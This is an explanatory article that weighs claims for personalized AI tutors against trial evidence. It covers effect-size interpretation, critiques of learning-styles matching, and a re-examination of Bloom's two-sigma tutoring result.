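# Evidence and hype in claims about personalized AI tutoring

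## What is claimed for AI tutors, and how is learning measured?

A personalized AI tutor is a computer program that teaches one student at a time and adapts its teaching to that student. Researchers have built such programs since the 1980s. The older ones estimate what a student knows, often only from right and wrong answers, and pick hints and problems to match. The newer generative AI tutors run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and converse with the student in ordinary language. Schools from Tennessee to Sierra Leone have tried them. Their promoters expect very large gains in learning, but the results so far range from lower grades to gains that would be impressive for any school program.

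Sal Khan, founder of the online-lesson nonprofit Khan Academy, made the best-known claim for AI tutors in his April 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*. He proposed giving "every student on the planet" an artificial personal tutor and demonstrated an early one called Khanmigo. Khan relied on the work of Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist who claimed in 1984, based on experiments by two doctoral students, that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are, and statisticians write it with the Greek letter sigma. Bloom called his finding the "2 sigma problem" because no school system could afford a tutor for every child. Khan told the audience that a gain of this size could make an average student exceptional, and that AI offered a chance to turn the problem into "a 2 sigma opportunity".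 Some descriptions of the talk go further by calling AI a solution. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* lists the talk as "The Two Sigma Solution", and a heading in Khan Academy's own summary, *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk*, pairs Bloom's problem with "AI's solution".

More recent claims are based on trials, and the gains differ in size and in the units used to report them. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, announced for Google DeepMind that students who used its Gemini tutor had gained 0.258 SD in math in eight weeks, or "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress". Two months later Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, called a gain of 0.14 SD "a genuinely strong result". He may be right, even though the gain is only about a fourteenth of two sigma (2 SD).

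### What "personalized" can mean

"Personalized" can mean several things. A program can adapt the medium, for instance by showing diagrams to a student with a "visual" learning style and text to a "verbal" one. It can adapt the pace, keeping students on a unit until they pass a quiz. It can choose the order of problems based on an estimate of what each student knows, or fit its feedback to a particular mistake. It can also pick topics that interest the student, or hold a conversation that follows the student's questions.

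Khan's demonstration was mostly about feedback, topics and conversation. When a student made a mistake in an algebra problem, Khanmigo asked for the student's reasoning and identified the likely error, which was failing to multiply both terms in a bracket by negative two. It connected a video on the size of cells to nutrition for a student who hoped to become a professional athlete. A student in India who was puzzled by the green light in *The Great Gatsby* asked the chatbot about it while it played Jay Gatsby.

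If students do better with a product that does all of this at once, nobody can tell which kind of adaptation helped, or whether they just practiced more. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of adaptation separately, in a Python course at ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot. The only difference was that one group got practice problems in a fixed order and the other in an order adapted to each student. The adapted order raised final exam scores by 0.15 SD. Because both groups had the chatbot, this is the effect of adding one kind of personalization to it, and the effect of the chatbot itself was not measured.

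### Who is compared with whom

Comparing students who use a tutor a lot with those who do not does not by itself show that the tutor helped. In Deer Valley, Arizona, middle schoolers who solved at least two problems a week with an AI math tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, pointed out that the regular users may have been keener to practice math and might have done just as well without Goblins.

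A randomized trial addresses this doubt by using chance to decide who gets the tutor. Keen and reluctant students are then split roughly evenly between the two groups, so a difference in later scores that is too big for luck must come from the tutor. Researchers can randomly assign individual students, as in Taipei, or whole classes. At the University of Maryland, they randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. Assigning whole classes makes it harder for students to share the tool with the other group, but the result is less certain because there are far fewer independent assignments.

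Some students who are given a tutor never use it. The intention-to-treat effect includes these students because it is the average effect of offering the tool. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment with 211 undergraduates in which one group was allowed to use AI while studying. About 70 percent of that group used it, and the results cover the whole group, including the 30 percent who did not. The effect of offering tutoring can be much smaller than the effect of receiving it. In a Chicago trial of intensive human tutoring, the gain in math was 0.23 SD for students who received the tutoring and 0.13 SD across everyone who was offered it.

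Khan's 0.14 SD is the narrower kind of figure. It comes from a trial of Khan Academy and Khanmigo in Tennessee, where the intention-to-treat effect over two years was about 0.06 SD. Khan prefers the higher number because it describes students who stayed in the remedial math program for the whole second year. Roughly two in five students in the study had moved out of it. The effect on those who stayed is worth knowing, but a school district that buys the software for everyone will get something closer to 0.06 SD. Students were also not randomly assigned to stay, so the higher number may partly reflect differences between those who stayed and those who left.

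Any such number also depends on what the control group was doing, which researchers call the control condition. Khan rightly points out that in 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools the control students were using other math software, so the trial measured what Khan Academy added beyond its competitors. Contractor and Reyes make the same distinction across the AI literature, where some researchers compare AI with business as usual and others with active teaching, note-taking or human tutors. A tutor that does better than business as usual may show no advantage over the others. In a well-known case from preschool research, early evaluations of the Perry Preschool found larger effects than later ones of Head Start, partly because almost all the Perry control children were at home, while most of the Head Start control children went to some other preschool.

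It also matters whether students can use the AI during the test, because only an unassisted test measures what they have learned. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with access to AI produced essays 0.34 SD better than the control group's, but the chatbot had written part of some of them. A week later, when neither group could use AI, the difference was 0.24 SD.

### From standard deviations to percentiles

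Tests have different scales, so researchers convert the difference between two groups into an effect size:

effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

*How should educational effects be communicated to teachers?* (Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis, 2021) gives an example from England's national math test for 10- and 11-year-olds, which has an average score of 105.0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 7.27. A program that raises the average to 106.1 has an effect size of 1.1 ÷ 7.27, or 0.15 SD.

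If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size converts directly into a change in percentile rank. Bloom's 2.0 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. The average effect of human tutoring in randomized studies, which Education Next puts at 0.37 SD, would move the same student to the 64th. Khan's 0.14 SD would move the student to the 56th, and the 0.06 SD for all the Tennessee students to the 52nd. Students far from the middle move up fewer places for the same gain, because fewer classmates have scores close to theirs. For example, a gain of 0.23 SD moves a student at the 50th percentile to the 59th, but a student at the 10th only to the 15th.

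An effect size also depends on which SD the researchers divide by. The Chicago tutoring effect was 0.23 SD when they divided by the spread of scores in the control group, and 0.19 SD when they used the wider spread of students nationally. Any program for a narrow group of students, such as those below grade level, will have a larger effect size if the evaluator divides by the spread within that group instead of the national spread.

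### What is normal in education

All of these results are far below 2.0 SD, but they compare better with the effects of other things that schools have tried. Many researchers still use thresholds that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s, with 0.2 SD as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Cohen based them on a handful of small laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) instead used 747 randomized trials in which students took standardized achievement tests. Half of the effects were 0.10 SD or less, and a quarter were zero or negative. Kraft therefore proposed calling anything under 0.05 SD small, 0.05 to 0.20 medium, and 0.20 or more large. Only one effect in a hundred was above 1.08 SD, so a program with a true effect of 2.0 SD would be very rare.

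Fifth graders improve by only about 0.40 SD in a whole year, and Kraft attributes around 40 percent of that to schooling. A year of school is therefore worth about 0.16 SD, which helps justify a threshold for "large" that may seem low. Cost also matters, since a small gain from cheap software can be better value than a bigger one from an expensive program. Failure is still common. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft (2023) found that 36 percent of effects were below 0.05 SD and expects that publication bias, the tendency of unsuccessful studies to go unpublished, hides many more.

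The company Goblins advertises a gain of 0.20 SD in eight weeks at a Bronx high school as about ten times what a typical math tool achieves. It got this ratio by treating Kraft's median of 0.10 SD as the gain from a full school year and scaling it down to 0.02 SD for eight weeks. But the median is the middle result from a set of trials and doesn't measure growth per week. The Bronx evaluation also wasn't randomized, unlike all the trials behind Kraft's median.

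Some study designs produce larger measured effects almost regardless of the program being tested. The best-documented example is the researcher-made test, which an evaluator writes to fit the lessons. According to Kraft, effects on such tests are often two to four times as large as those on broad state tests. For human tutoring, an early meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) found an average effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests and 0.27 SD on standardized ones. A few weeks of teaching can cover most of the material on a narrow test, but only a small part of the skills, built up over years, that a broad test measures.

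Short courses on unfamiliar topics have the same advantage, because everyone starts near zero and nobody has had time to forget. Contractor and Reyes gave students up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing, followed by five multiple-choice questions. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher immediately afterward and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Both effects are large on Kraft's scale, but that scale is for standardized achievement tests, and it would be a mistake to expect the same chatbot to raise state exam scores by anything like 0.28 SD. Small studies also tend to report larger effects. In Kraft's collection, the median effect was 0.24 SD in samples of up to 100 students and 0.03 SD in samples above 2,000, in part because small studies with unimpressive results are less likely to be published.

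### Why "months of learning" misleads

Few people outside research know how large an effect of 0.15 SD is, so companies and evaluators often convert it into learning time by dividing it by the amount students typically gain in a year. The result depends on which typical gain they use, and there is no agreed figure.

| Gain | Average student rises to | Time equivalent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
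| 0.11 SD | 54th percentile | about 3 months | Accelerate, the study's sponsor, in Barshay |
| 0.15 SD | 56th percentile | 2 months | Lortie-Forgues and colleagues, on an English scale |
| 0.15 SD | 56th percentile | 6 to 9 months | Chung and colleagues |
| 0.18 SD | 57th percentile | "roughly a full year" | Goblins |
| 0.258 SD | 60th percentile | 1.2 to 1.7 years | Ghahramani |

An effect of 0.15 SD converts to two months of learning in England, about four at the rate Accelerate used for Deer Valley, and up to nine in Taipei. For the Taipei conversion, Chung and colleagues assumed that students gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, the World Bank's range for strong school systems such as those of the United States and Finland. They disclose this in a footnote, along with a lower pooled range of 0.15 to 0.21 SD. Ghahramani's announcement of the Sierra Leone result has no such note, but dividing the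 effect of 0.258 SD by 0.21 and by 0.15 gives the published 1.2 and 1.7 years after rounding. Using the Taipei range instead would reduce the result to about ten to fifteen months.

Yearly gains also fall steeply with age. American reading scores rise by about 1.5 SD between kindergarten and first grade, by 0.40 SD between fourth and fifth, and by 0.06 SD in the last year of high school. A gain of 0.10 SD therefore equals a few weeks of learning for a six-year-old and more than a year and a half for a seventeen-year-old. When the yearly gain is close to zero, dividing by it gives meaningless results. In RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019), John Pane and Matthew Baird describe a loss of 0.20 SD in eleventh-grade reading that one method converted into a gain of 37 years and another into a loss of 276. Their less extreme examples are perhaps more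 worrying, since nobody would notice the error. An investment fund converted the result of one of Pane and Baird's own studies of personalized learning into 122 extra days of learning a year and used the figure to argue for spending $4 billion. Pane and Baird calculated 25 days from the same study, and they did not trust that number either.

The Education Endowment Foundation, which funds school trials in England, converts its results into months of progress "to help schools interpret the potential impact", as it explains in Tes' *The EEF view*. When Lortie-Forgues and colleagues asked 250 teachers how informative they found five ways of stating a result, months of progress scored 5.0 out of 7, while percentile gains, which Pane and Baird recommend, scored 3.3. But a second group of 250 teachers, who saw the same five statements as if they described separate programs, rated the program described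 in months the most effective, although all five statements represented the same effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The first group found the share of students who pass the test the most informative format. In this case, that share would rise from 79 to 83.2 percent. This format requires no guess about how much children learn in a year, though the size of the rise depends on the pass mark.

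## Does matching lessons to learning styles help?

A tutor that shows diagrams to "visual" students and text to "verbal" ones relies on the theory of learning styles, which holds that different kinds of teaching suit different people. The theory has many versions, 71 of which Coffield and colleagues described in a 2004 review. The best known is VARK, a questionnaire that sorts people by their preferences into visual, auditory, read/write and kinesthetic (hands-on) learners. David Kolb's inventory separates people who prefer concrete experience from those who prefer abstract ideas. Most versions share the matching hypothesis, the claim that students learn more when teaching fits their style. If it is true, an AI tutor that can turn any lesson into a picture, a podcast or an exercise would be an ideal way to apply it.

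### The crossover test

*Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) sets out the usual test of whether matching lessons to learning styles helps. Researchers sort students by style, then randomly assign the students in each group to a method, such as pictures or text. Everyone then takes the same exam. The results support matching only if the best method for one group is different from the best method for the other, which statisticians call a crossover.

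Results can look like support for matching and still fail the last condition. Suppose an experiment produces these average scores:

| | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Visual learners | 70 | 60 |
| Verbal learners | 65 | 60 |

If the groups are the same size, students with matched lessons average 65 (70 for visual learners with pictures, 60 for verbal learners with text), and students with unmatched lessons average 62.5. Matching seems to add 2.5 points, an effect size of 0.31 if the standard deviation is 8 points. But the verbal learners also did better with pictures, so matching would lower their average score by five points. Giving everyone pictures would raise the overall average to 67.5 without requiring a learning-styles questionnaire.

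The apparent benefit of matching depends on how much each group gains from pictures:

matched average − unmatched average = ½ × (visual learners' gain from pictures − verbal learners' gain from pictures)

In this example, the result is ½ × (10 − 5) = 2.5. A positive result means only that pictures help visual learners more than they help verbal ones. Matching would be justified only if verbal learners did worse with pictures than with text. If they scored 55 with pictures instead of 65, matched lessons would still average 65, but pictures for everyone would average 62.5 and text for everyone 60. It would then be worth finding out which learners are visual and which are verbal.

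This requirement may seem too strict. If pictures were expensive and helped visual learners but made no difference to verbal learners, a school might sensibly reserve them for the visual learners. Pashler and colleagues accept this point, but they found no results of that kind in the learning-styles literature either.

Among several thousand articles on learning styles, Pashler and colleagues found only one study that arguably met their standard of evidence. Sternberg and colleagues (1999) tested 324 gifted high school students for analytical, creative and practical ability, and randomly assigned those with one clear strength to different versions of a psychology course at Yale. Students whose version matched their strength did better on two of the three kinds of assessment. Pashler and colleagues gave this result little weight because Sternberg's team did not report the raw scores, removed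 some outlying results without saying why, and based the finding on about a third of the students. The study also had little to do with the learning styles used in the products that companies were selling to schools.

Better-designed experiments found no benefit. Massa and Mayer (2006) gave college students a computer lesson on electronics, with extra help as either text or diagrams. They sorted the students in nearly 20 ways, by preference and by ability, and matched help was no better under any of these groupings. Cook and colleagues got a similar result with 123 medical residents. Pashler and colleagues concluded that schools had no good reason to assess learning styles, though they added that many versions of the theory had not been properly tested.

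### The strongest evidence for matching

A 2024 meta-analysis of 21 experiments, with 1,712 participants, found that matching teaching to learning styles raised scores by 0.31 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57). Most critics of learning styles would not have predicted this. Another meta-analysis found a similar gain, 0.28 SD, for well-designed multimedia lessons. Statistical checks on the learning-styles meta-analysis showed no sign of publication bias, although all but two of its studies came from journals. In a few experiments, learners of both styles clearly did better with their own method. In Kassaian (2007), 66 university students learned new vocabulary by listening or by looking, and matching raised the scores of both auditory and visual learners by 0.64 to 0.80 SD.

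But the imaginary experiment above also produced an effect of 0.31 SD without a crossover, and some of the real experiments have the same pattern. Rassaei (2018) gave 62 learners of English reading passages with pop-up definitions of new words, in either text or audio. Auditory learners did about 2 SD better with audio, and visual learners also did better with audio, by about 1.4 SD. Averaging the two groups still gives matching an apparent benefit of almost 0.4 SD, although the obvious lesson is to give everyone audio. In a memory experiment by Cuevas and Dawson (2018), picturing a statement worked far better than thinking about its sound for both auditory and visual learners.

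The meta-analysis therefore also counted crossovers, and found them in only 11 of 42 outcome measures, or 26 percent. Even this may be generous, since a crossover was counted whenever both groups scored higher with matched teaching, by any margin. If the method made no difference, each group would score higher with its matched method about half the time by chance, and both groups would do so about a quarter of the time. Some of the 11 may still be real, because chance crossovers are rarer when one method is better for everyone, as it was in several of these studies. But four of them come from a single history lesson with only 15 verbal learners, and two of the most impressive come from experiments with 13 language students and 18 trainee pilots.

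The studies were also weak in other ways. Only five of the 21 met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's reviewer of education research, and most of the studies that found a crossover did not. The most common problem was that researchers had not reported how reliable their tests were. Nearly all the experiments lasted a single session, so they cannot show whether any benefit would last through a term of teaching. 85 percent of the experiments also left out students whose style was unclear, though a school or an AI tutor would have to teach those students too. Rogowsky and colleagues (2020), for example, excluded 73 fifth graders who had similar preferences for listening and reading, and kept 34.

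Even if each group learns better from matched lessons, the cause might not be learning style. People who call themselves read/write learners may simply be good readers. Kam and colleagues (2020) had 60 students of English watch a lecture with or without captions and found that matching helped both groups. But they had sorted the students with a test of how much they relied on captions, which may measure listening skill more than style.

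Students' expectations could also affect their scores. Moser and Zumbach (2015) gave students a learning-styles questionnaire and then told them a made-up result. Students scored higher when their materials matched the invented style, but matching their actual style made no difference. In most of the pooled experiments, students answered questions about their preferences before the lesson, and they may have tried harder when the lesson suited their answers.

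The meta-analysis describes the benefits as "too small and too infrequent to warrant widespread adoption" and recommends lessons that combine media for everyone, such as text with pictures. This seems the right reading of the data. The average effect gives some reason to run better experiments, but a school that matched lessons to learning styles today could easily give half its students the worse version of a lesson.

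### Styles and study strategies

In 2025, John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary of the University of Melbourne drew on 17 earlier meta-analyses and found a much smaller effect. They put the average effect of matching at 0.04 SD, according to the abstract in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). That would move an average student up by less than two percentiles. The 2024 meta-analysis covered only styles based on the senses, so the two figures come from different bodies of evidence. They also conflict less than they seem to, since the 2024 estimate is uncertain enough to allow an effect as low as 0.05 SD.

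Peterson and Meissel (2015) also found average effects close to zero when they pooled 15 studies, according to *Learning styles*, part of ACU's INSPIRE toolkit for university teachers in Australia. The studies used a computer test by the psychologist Richard Riding that places people on two scales, one from verbal to visual thinking and the other from seeing wholes to analyzing parts.

Hattie and O'Leary found a stronger result, an average correlation of 0.24, in studies that only looked for a link between students' styles and their achievement. Style therefore accounts for less than 6 percent of the variation in achievement (0.24 squared is 0.058), but the correlation is equivalent to a difference of about 0.49 SD between two groups of equal size. Anyone who mistook it for the effect of matching would think that learning styles work very well.

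These correlational studies do not test matching, because nobody varies the teaching. In a typical example, *Cognitive Style and Students' Academic Achievement*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 42 studies, reports a positive correlation between achievement and field independence, roughly the ability to pick out a detail from its surroundings. Even if this ability helps students get better grades, it does not follow that other students need a different kind of lesson.

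Hattie and O'Leary attribute many of the correlations to questionnaires that confuse styles with strategies. A student who agrees with "I look for links between ideas" might be classed as having a certain style, but looking for links is a way of studying that others can learn. Whitfield's *From Categories to Clarity* also argues that some questionnaires pick up effective study habits rather than types of learner. Hattie and O'Leary would rather have schools teach everyone good strategies and help students choose the right one for each task.

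Teachers can still find contradictory answers. McGill (2025), in *Learning Styles*, compared Hattie and O'Leary's paper with another recent meta-analysis that reached the opposite conclusion. As Rassaei's experiment illustrates, a positive average effect is not enough to settle the question. The studies behind it must also show which method was best for each group.

### Preferences and needs

People do have preferences about how they learn. They give fairly consistent answers when asked, and the answers predict what they do. In Massa and Mayer's experiments, students who said they preferred pictures tended to choose them when they had the choice, but did not learn more from them. The Chartered College's *Why is the myth of ‘learning styles’ so hard to slay?* says that it makes no sense to tell people they are wrong about their own preferences, but that catering to those preferences gave teachers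 extra work without improving learning.

An accessibility need differs from a learning style because the student cannot get the information in the other format. A blind student learns nothing from an unlabeled diagram, and a deaf student learns nothing from a recording without captions or a transcript. A crossover is easy to find here, since a silent diagram may be best for a sighted student, while a blind student needs a spoken description. An AI tutor should provide these formats, which requires knowing what the student can see and hear but no theory of learning styles. Adapting to prior knowledge doesn't require such a theory either, and Pashler and colleagues accept prior knowledge as a good reason to teach students differently.

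### How many teachers believe in matching

Belief in learning styles is far more common than the evidence justifies. *How Common Is Belief in the Learning Styles Neuromyth* (Newton and Salvi, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of educators' beliefs, with about 15,000 participants, and found that 89 percent believed in matching lessons to learning styles. Explaining the evidence to educators reduced belief by up to 37 percent in some of the studies. Hattie told EducationHQ, an Australian news site, that the idea was still in textbooks and on teacher-training programs' websites, often with no hint that anyone had questioned it.

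Pashler and colleagues suggest some reasons why the theory of learning styles is appealing. People like to learn what "type" they are, and parents want schools to treat their children as individuals. The theory also offers a comforting explanation when a child does badly, since the teaching may be at fault rather than the child's ability or effort.

Learning-style labels may do harm. EducationHQ describes research from 2023 in which parents, teachers and children rated "visual learners" as more intelligent than "hands-on learners". Parents and teachers also expected the visual learners to get better grades in most core subjects. An AI tutor that reported to a teacher that a child was a hands-on learner could therefore lower the teacher's expectations, even if the label had no effect on the lessons.

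### AI tutors that adapt to learning styles

Developers still build educational software around learning styles. *Adaptive Learning Mechanisms for Learning Management Systems* (2025), a review of online course software that adapts to students, lists several systems based on VARK or on the Felder-Silverman model, a scheme popular in engineering education. Tutopiya, a tutoring company, writes on its blog that AI platforms promise to match "each student's individual learning style", but adds that the best ones adapt to performance instead.

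General-purpose chatbots have learned the idea from their training texts. In *Einstein’s Beams and Feynman’s Colors*, Mishra (2025) recalls showing in 2023 that they would readily produce tables of teaching methods for visual, auditory and kinesthetic learners. A teacher who asks for a personalized lesson plan may get such a table without mentioning learning styles.

Some advocates of personalized learning have abandoned the theory. The Christensen Institute, a think tank that promotes new ways of organizing schools, says that discussing learning styles in the book *Disrupting Class* "in retrospect appears to be a mistake". It still maintains that people learn differently, which the experiments do not contradict.

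Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda (2026) take a more hopeful view in *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models*. They reviewed 41 studies and drew up tables that match AI tools to learning styles: an image generator for visual learners, a chatbot with a synthetic voice for auditory learners, and step-by-step guides to physical tasks for kinesthetic learners. The tables list a benefit for each tool, but the entries describe what the tool is supposed to do and give no effect sizes.

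Many of the studies that Nawarathne and colleagues cite measured something other than learning. Hashmi and colleagues (2024) looked at how generative AI affected the confidence and frustration of business students who were learning to program. Özdemir and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot could identify a student's Kolb learning style. Nawarathne and colleagues also mention an older e-learning system that improved performance by adapting to Kolb styles, but they do not say whether students with each style did best with the version designed for it.

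Weijers, Fidelis de Castilho and colleagues came closer to a proper test in *Quantifying learning-style adaptation in effectiveness of LLM teaching*. In their small pilot, GPT-4 adapted its teaching to students' styles, while a control group received standard content. Their preliminary finding was that GPT-4 could write in ways that suited different styles, which they took as a sign that it might improve engagement and comprehension. But even a large trial of this design could not show that students learn best from lessons matched to their style, because no student gets a lesson meant for another style. If the adapted lessons came out ahead, they might simply be better for students of any style.

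Other researchers have moved from learning styles to personality. *PATS* (2026) links 17 teaching strategies to personality traits and has a chatbot choose among them. The researchers had studied 281 conversations between Italian high school students and a GPT-based tutor, and found that the tutor answered questions in much the same way whatever the student's personality. They tried their alternative in conversations where a language model played the student. Such simulations can show that the tutor varies its approach, but not that anyone learns more as a result. Matching lessons to personality traits such as introversion and extraversion would need the same crossover test as matching them to learning styles.

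AI weakens one old objection to matching lessons to learning styles, that it costs too much. In 2008, Pashler and colleagues found a company charging about $5 per student for a style assessment and $1,225 to train a teacher in its methods, and someone still had to prepare several versions of each lesson. A chatbot can write all the versions in seconds. But cheaper matching is no use if the matched lesson is worse for some students, like the verbal learners in the example who scored five points lower when given text.

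Nawarathne and colleagues partly concede this. They warn against treating styles as fixed traits and suggest that AI could offer each lesson in several formats at once and let students choose. Combining formats is sensible and makes the style questionnaire unnecessary. Letting students choose is riskier, because students in Massa and Mayer's study chose the format they preferred and did not learn more as a result.

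## Did tutoring ever raise scores by two standard deviations?

Tutoring did raise scores by two standard deviations in two small experiments at the University of Chicago around 1980. Benjamin Bloom made the result famous in a 1984 paper, *The 2 Sigma Problem*, which has been cited about 5,000 times. But the tutored students also got extra quizzes and time and specially trained tutors, and the test covered only what they had studied in the previous three weeks. In later trials, human tutoring raised scores by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations on average, and by much less when thousands of students took part.

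### What Bloom had to go on

Bloom said tutoring provided "the best learning conditions we can devise" and took its success as proof that most students could learn far more than they do. He was searching, in the words of the paper's subtitle, for "methods of group instruction as effective as one-to-one tutoring", and did not propose a tutor for every child.

The best-known part of the paper is a figure that compares the scores of tutored students with those of a conventional class. Khan showed it in his talk. Paul von Hippel, a professor at the University of Texas who went back to the original research for Education Next, points out that Bloom drew the curves by hand to illustrate a two-sigma gain and did not fit them to any data.

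Bloom also ranked teaching methods in a table, with tutoring at the top (2.00 SD), followed by reinforcement (1.20) and mastery learning (1.00), in which students must pass a quiz on each unit before they move on. He said he had adapted the table from a research summary that Herbert Walberg of the University of Illinois at Chicago had published a month earlier. But Walberg put tutoring at 0.40 SD, behind nine other methods. Bloom kept the 0.40 but relabeled it "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring", and listed tutoring in general at 2.00.

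Von Hippel finds the new label puzzling, but Bloom may have had a good reason for it. According to *Cross-Age Tutoring*, a later review, the main meta-analysis of tutoring at the time, by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik (1982), covered programs that used schoolchildren as tutors. Kulik and Fletcher, who reviewed tutoring software, give its average effect as 0.40 SD. If Walberg took his number from there, Bloom was right to distinguish child tutors from trained adults. Even so, Bloom's only evidence for 2.00 SD came from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke.

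### The two experiments

Anania and Burke each randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to one of three kinds of teaching. The fourth and fifth graders learned probability and the eighth graders learned cartography, topics chosen because they were new to the students. The experiments lasted three weeks. *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*, a No More Marking critique based on one of the dissertations, describes 11 lessons of 40 minutes, with the final test straight afterward.

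One group had ordinary whole-class lessons and took a quiz at the end of each unit. The mastery-learning group also had whole-class lessons, but got feedback and further testing after the quizzes. The third group learned only from tutors instead of attending class. Tutored students who scored below 80 percent on a quiz (90 percent in Burke's experiment) went over what they had missed and took a second quiz with new questions. If they fell short again, they got more feedback and another quiz.

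On the final test, the tutored students outscored the whole-class group by an average of two standard deviations. In the dissertation that No More Marking examined, the tutors were undergraduates, and two of the grades had too few tutors, so those tutors taught students in groups of three instead of individually.

The experiments were good for student work on a small budget. Random assignment made it unlikely that the tutored students were just more able or more motivated, and Anania and Burke also compared them with a mastery-learning group, which was a more demanding test. The results followed a similar pattern in every grade and in both dissertations. Von Hippel had expected little from 40-year-old student research, half of it unpublished, but he was surprised to find "a lot to like" and has no doubt that the two-sigma difference was real.

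### How much of the gain came from tutoring?

The mastery-learning students had no tutors and still scored about 1.1 SD higher than the whole-class group. That would move an average student to the 86th percentile. Von Hippel therefore credits tutoring with the remaining 0.9 SD:

| | No correction or retests | Correction and retests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-class lessons | 0 (baseline) | about 1.1 SD |
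| Tutoring | not tested | about 2.0 SD |

Kulik and Fletcher divide the total slightly differently, into 1.2 and 0.8 SD, and stress that neither dissertation tested tutoring alone. The 0.9 SD is therefore only what tutors added for students who were already getting correction and retests. Good tutors notice mistakes as students make them, which may partly replace quizzes. If so, tutoring without retests might have raised scores by more than 0.9 SD. But if tutors helped mainly because they had quiz results to work from, tutoring alone might have raised scores by less.

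Bloom knew about the retests but did not think they mattered, because "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small". Anania's results suggest otherwise. Her tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first in week one, 20 points higher in week two and 30 in week three. Some of this improvement might have happened without correction, since students who do badly on one quiz are often unlucky and tend to do better on the next. But taking quizzes is a good way to learn, especially when someone explains the mistakes, and psychologists understand this better now than they did in 1984.

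The quizzes and corrections also took time. According to Burke, tutored students got about an hour more instruction a week than the whole-class group. If his lessons followed the timetable that No More Marking describes, the extra hour increased their teaching time by around 40 percent.

The remaining 0.9 SD was not all due to individual attention either. Anania and Burke trained the tutors to explain step by step, summarize often, ask leading questions and praise progress, but did not train the class teachers this way. A class teacher could use most of these techniques. Earlier studies had found no benefit from training tutors, but this training may have been unusually good, and we cannot tell from the experiments how much it contributed.

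Also, most schools add tutoring to normal lessons, whereas in Chicago it replaced them. In the 1982 meta-analysis, tutoring was about 50 percent more effective when it replaced class teaching than when it supplemented it. A school that sends students to a tutor after class should therefore expect a smaller gain, even if its tutors are just as good.

The test probably made the biggest difference. It covered only a few hours of new material, and Anania and Burke wrote it themselves. When everyone in a group is new to a topic, the spread of scores can be small, so a modest improvement equals many standard deviations. No More Marking gives the example of an eight-year-old who practices juggling a soccer ball with his father for a week, then manages 20 touches in a tournament where the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 2. His score is six standard deviations above the average, but he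 is still far less skilled than a professional player.

On a broad achievement test, 2.0 SD is roughly five years of learning for a middle or high school student. Anania and Burke did not claim that three weeks of tutoring produced that much learning. They also did not test the students again months later, so it is unclear how much of the gain lasted.

### Later trials

Anania and Burke replicated each other's result, but they had the same adviser, topics and basic design. According to Education Next, nobody has replicated their result since. People sometimes say that other researchers have confirmed Bloom's result. For example, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison writes in his list of questions about progress, quoted in Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, that "the results were replicated".

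Other tutoring studies have found much smaller effects. Von Hippel puts the average effect in the 1982 meta-analysis at 0.33 SD, while Kulik and Fletcher report 0.40 SD for the same work. The average for narrow tests alone was 0.84 SD, close to the 0.9 SD von Hippel attributes to tutoring in Chicago. Only one of the 65 studies, a 1972 dissertation in which 32 students had tutors, found a two-sigma effect.

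Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020), in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, pooled 96 randomized studies and found an average effect of 0.37 SD. None of the studies found an effect of two standard deviations. Schools and governments relied heavily on this meta-analysis when they turned to tutoring after the pandemic, but the estimate has since fallen. In the 2024 version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, the average is 0.288 SD across 89 trials, enough to move an average student to the 61st percentile instead of the 64th. A likely reason is that the new version, according to a summary by EdCentral, left out tests written by a program's own researchers or developers. The results for literacy (0.290) and math (0.268) are almost the same.

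The new average is also closer to the Chicago results than it looks. In the 1982 meta-analysis, the average on standardized tests was 0.27 SD, about a third of the average on narrow tests. Reducing the Chicago tutors' 0.9 SD in the same proportion gives 0.29 SD. This rough calculation suggests that Anania and Burke's tutors may have been about as effective as those in later trials.

Some trials still find effects of two standard deviations (SD) or more. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) collected 265 randomized trials, nearly three times as many as any earlier review. The highest 2.5 percent of their estimates ranged from 2.24 to 8.06 SD. An effect of 8 SD is hard to believe as a measure of learning, and excluding the extreme results lowered the average mainly for small programs. The lowest 2.5 percent ranged from −1.70 to −0.34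 SD, though few people would conclude from these that tutoring makes students much worse. The average was 0.42 SD, and they calculated that the effect of another program would probably fall between −0.31 and 1.16 SD.

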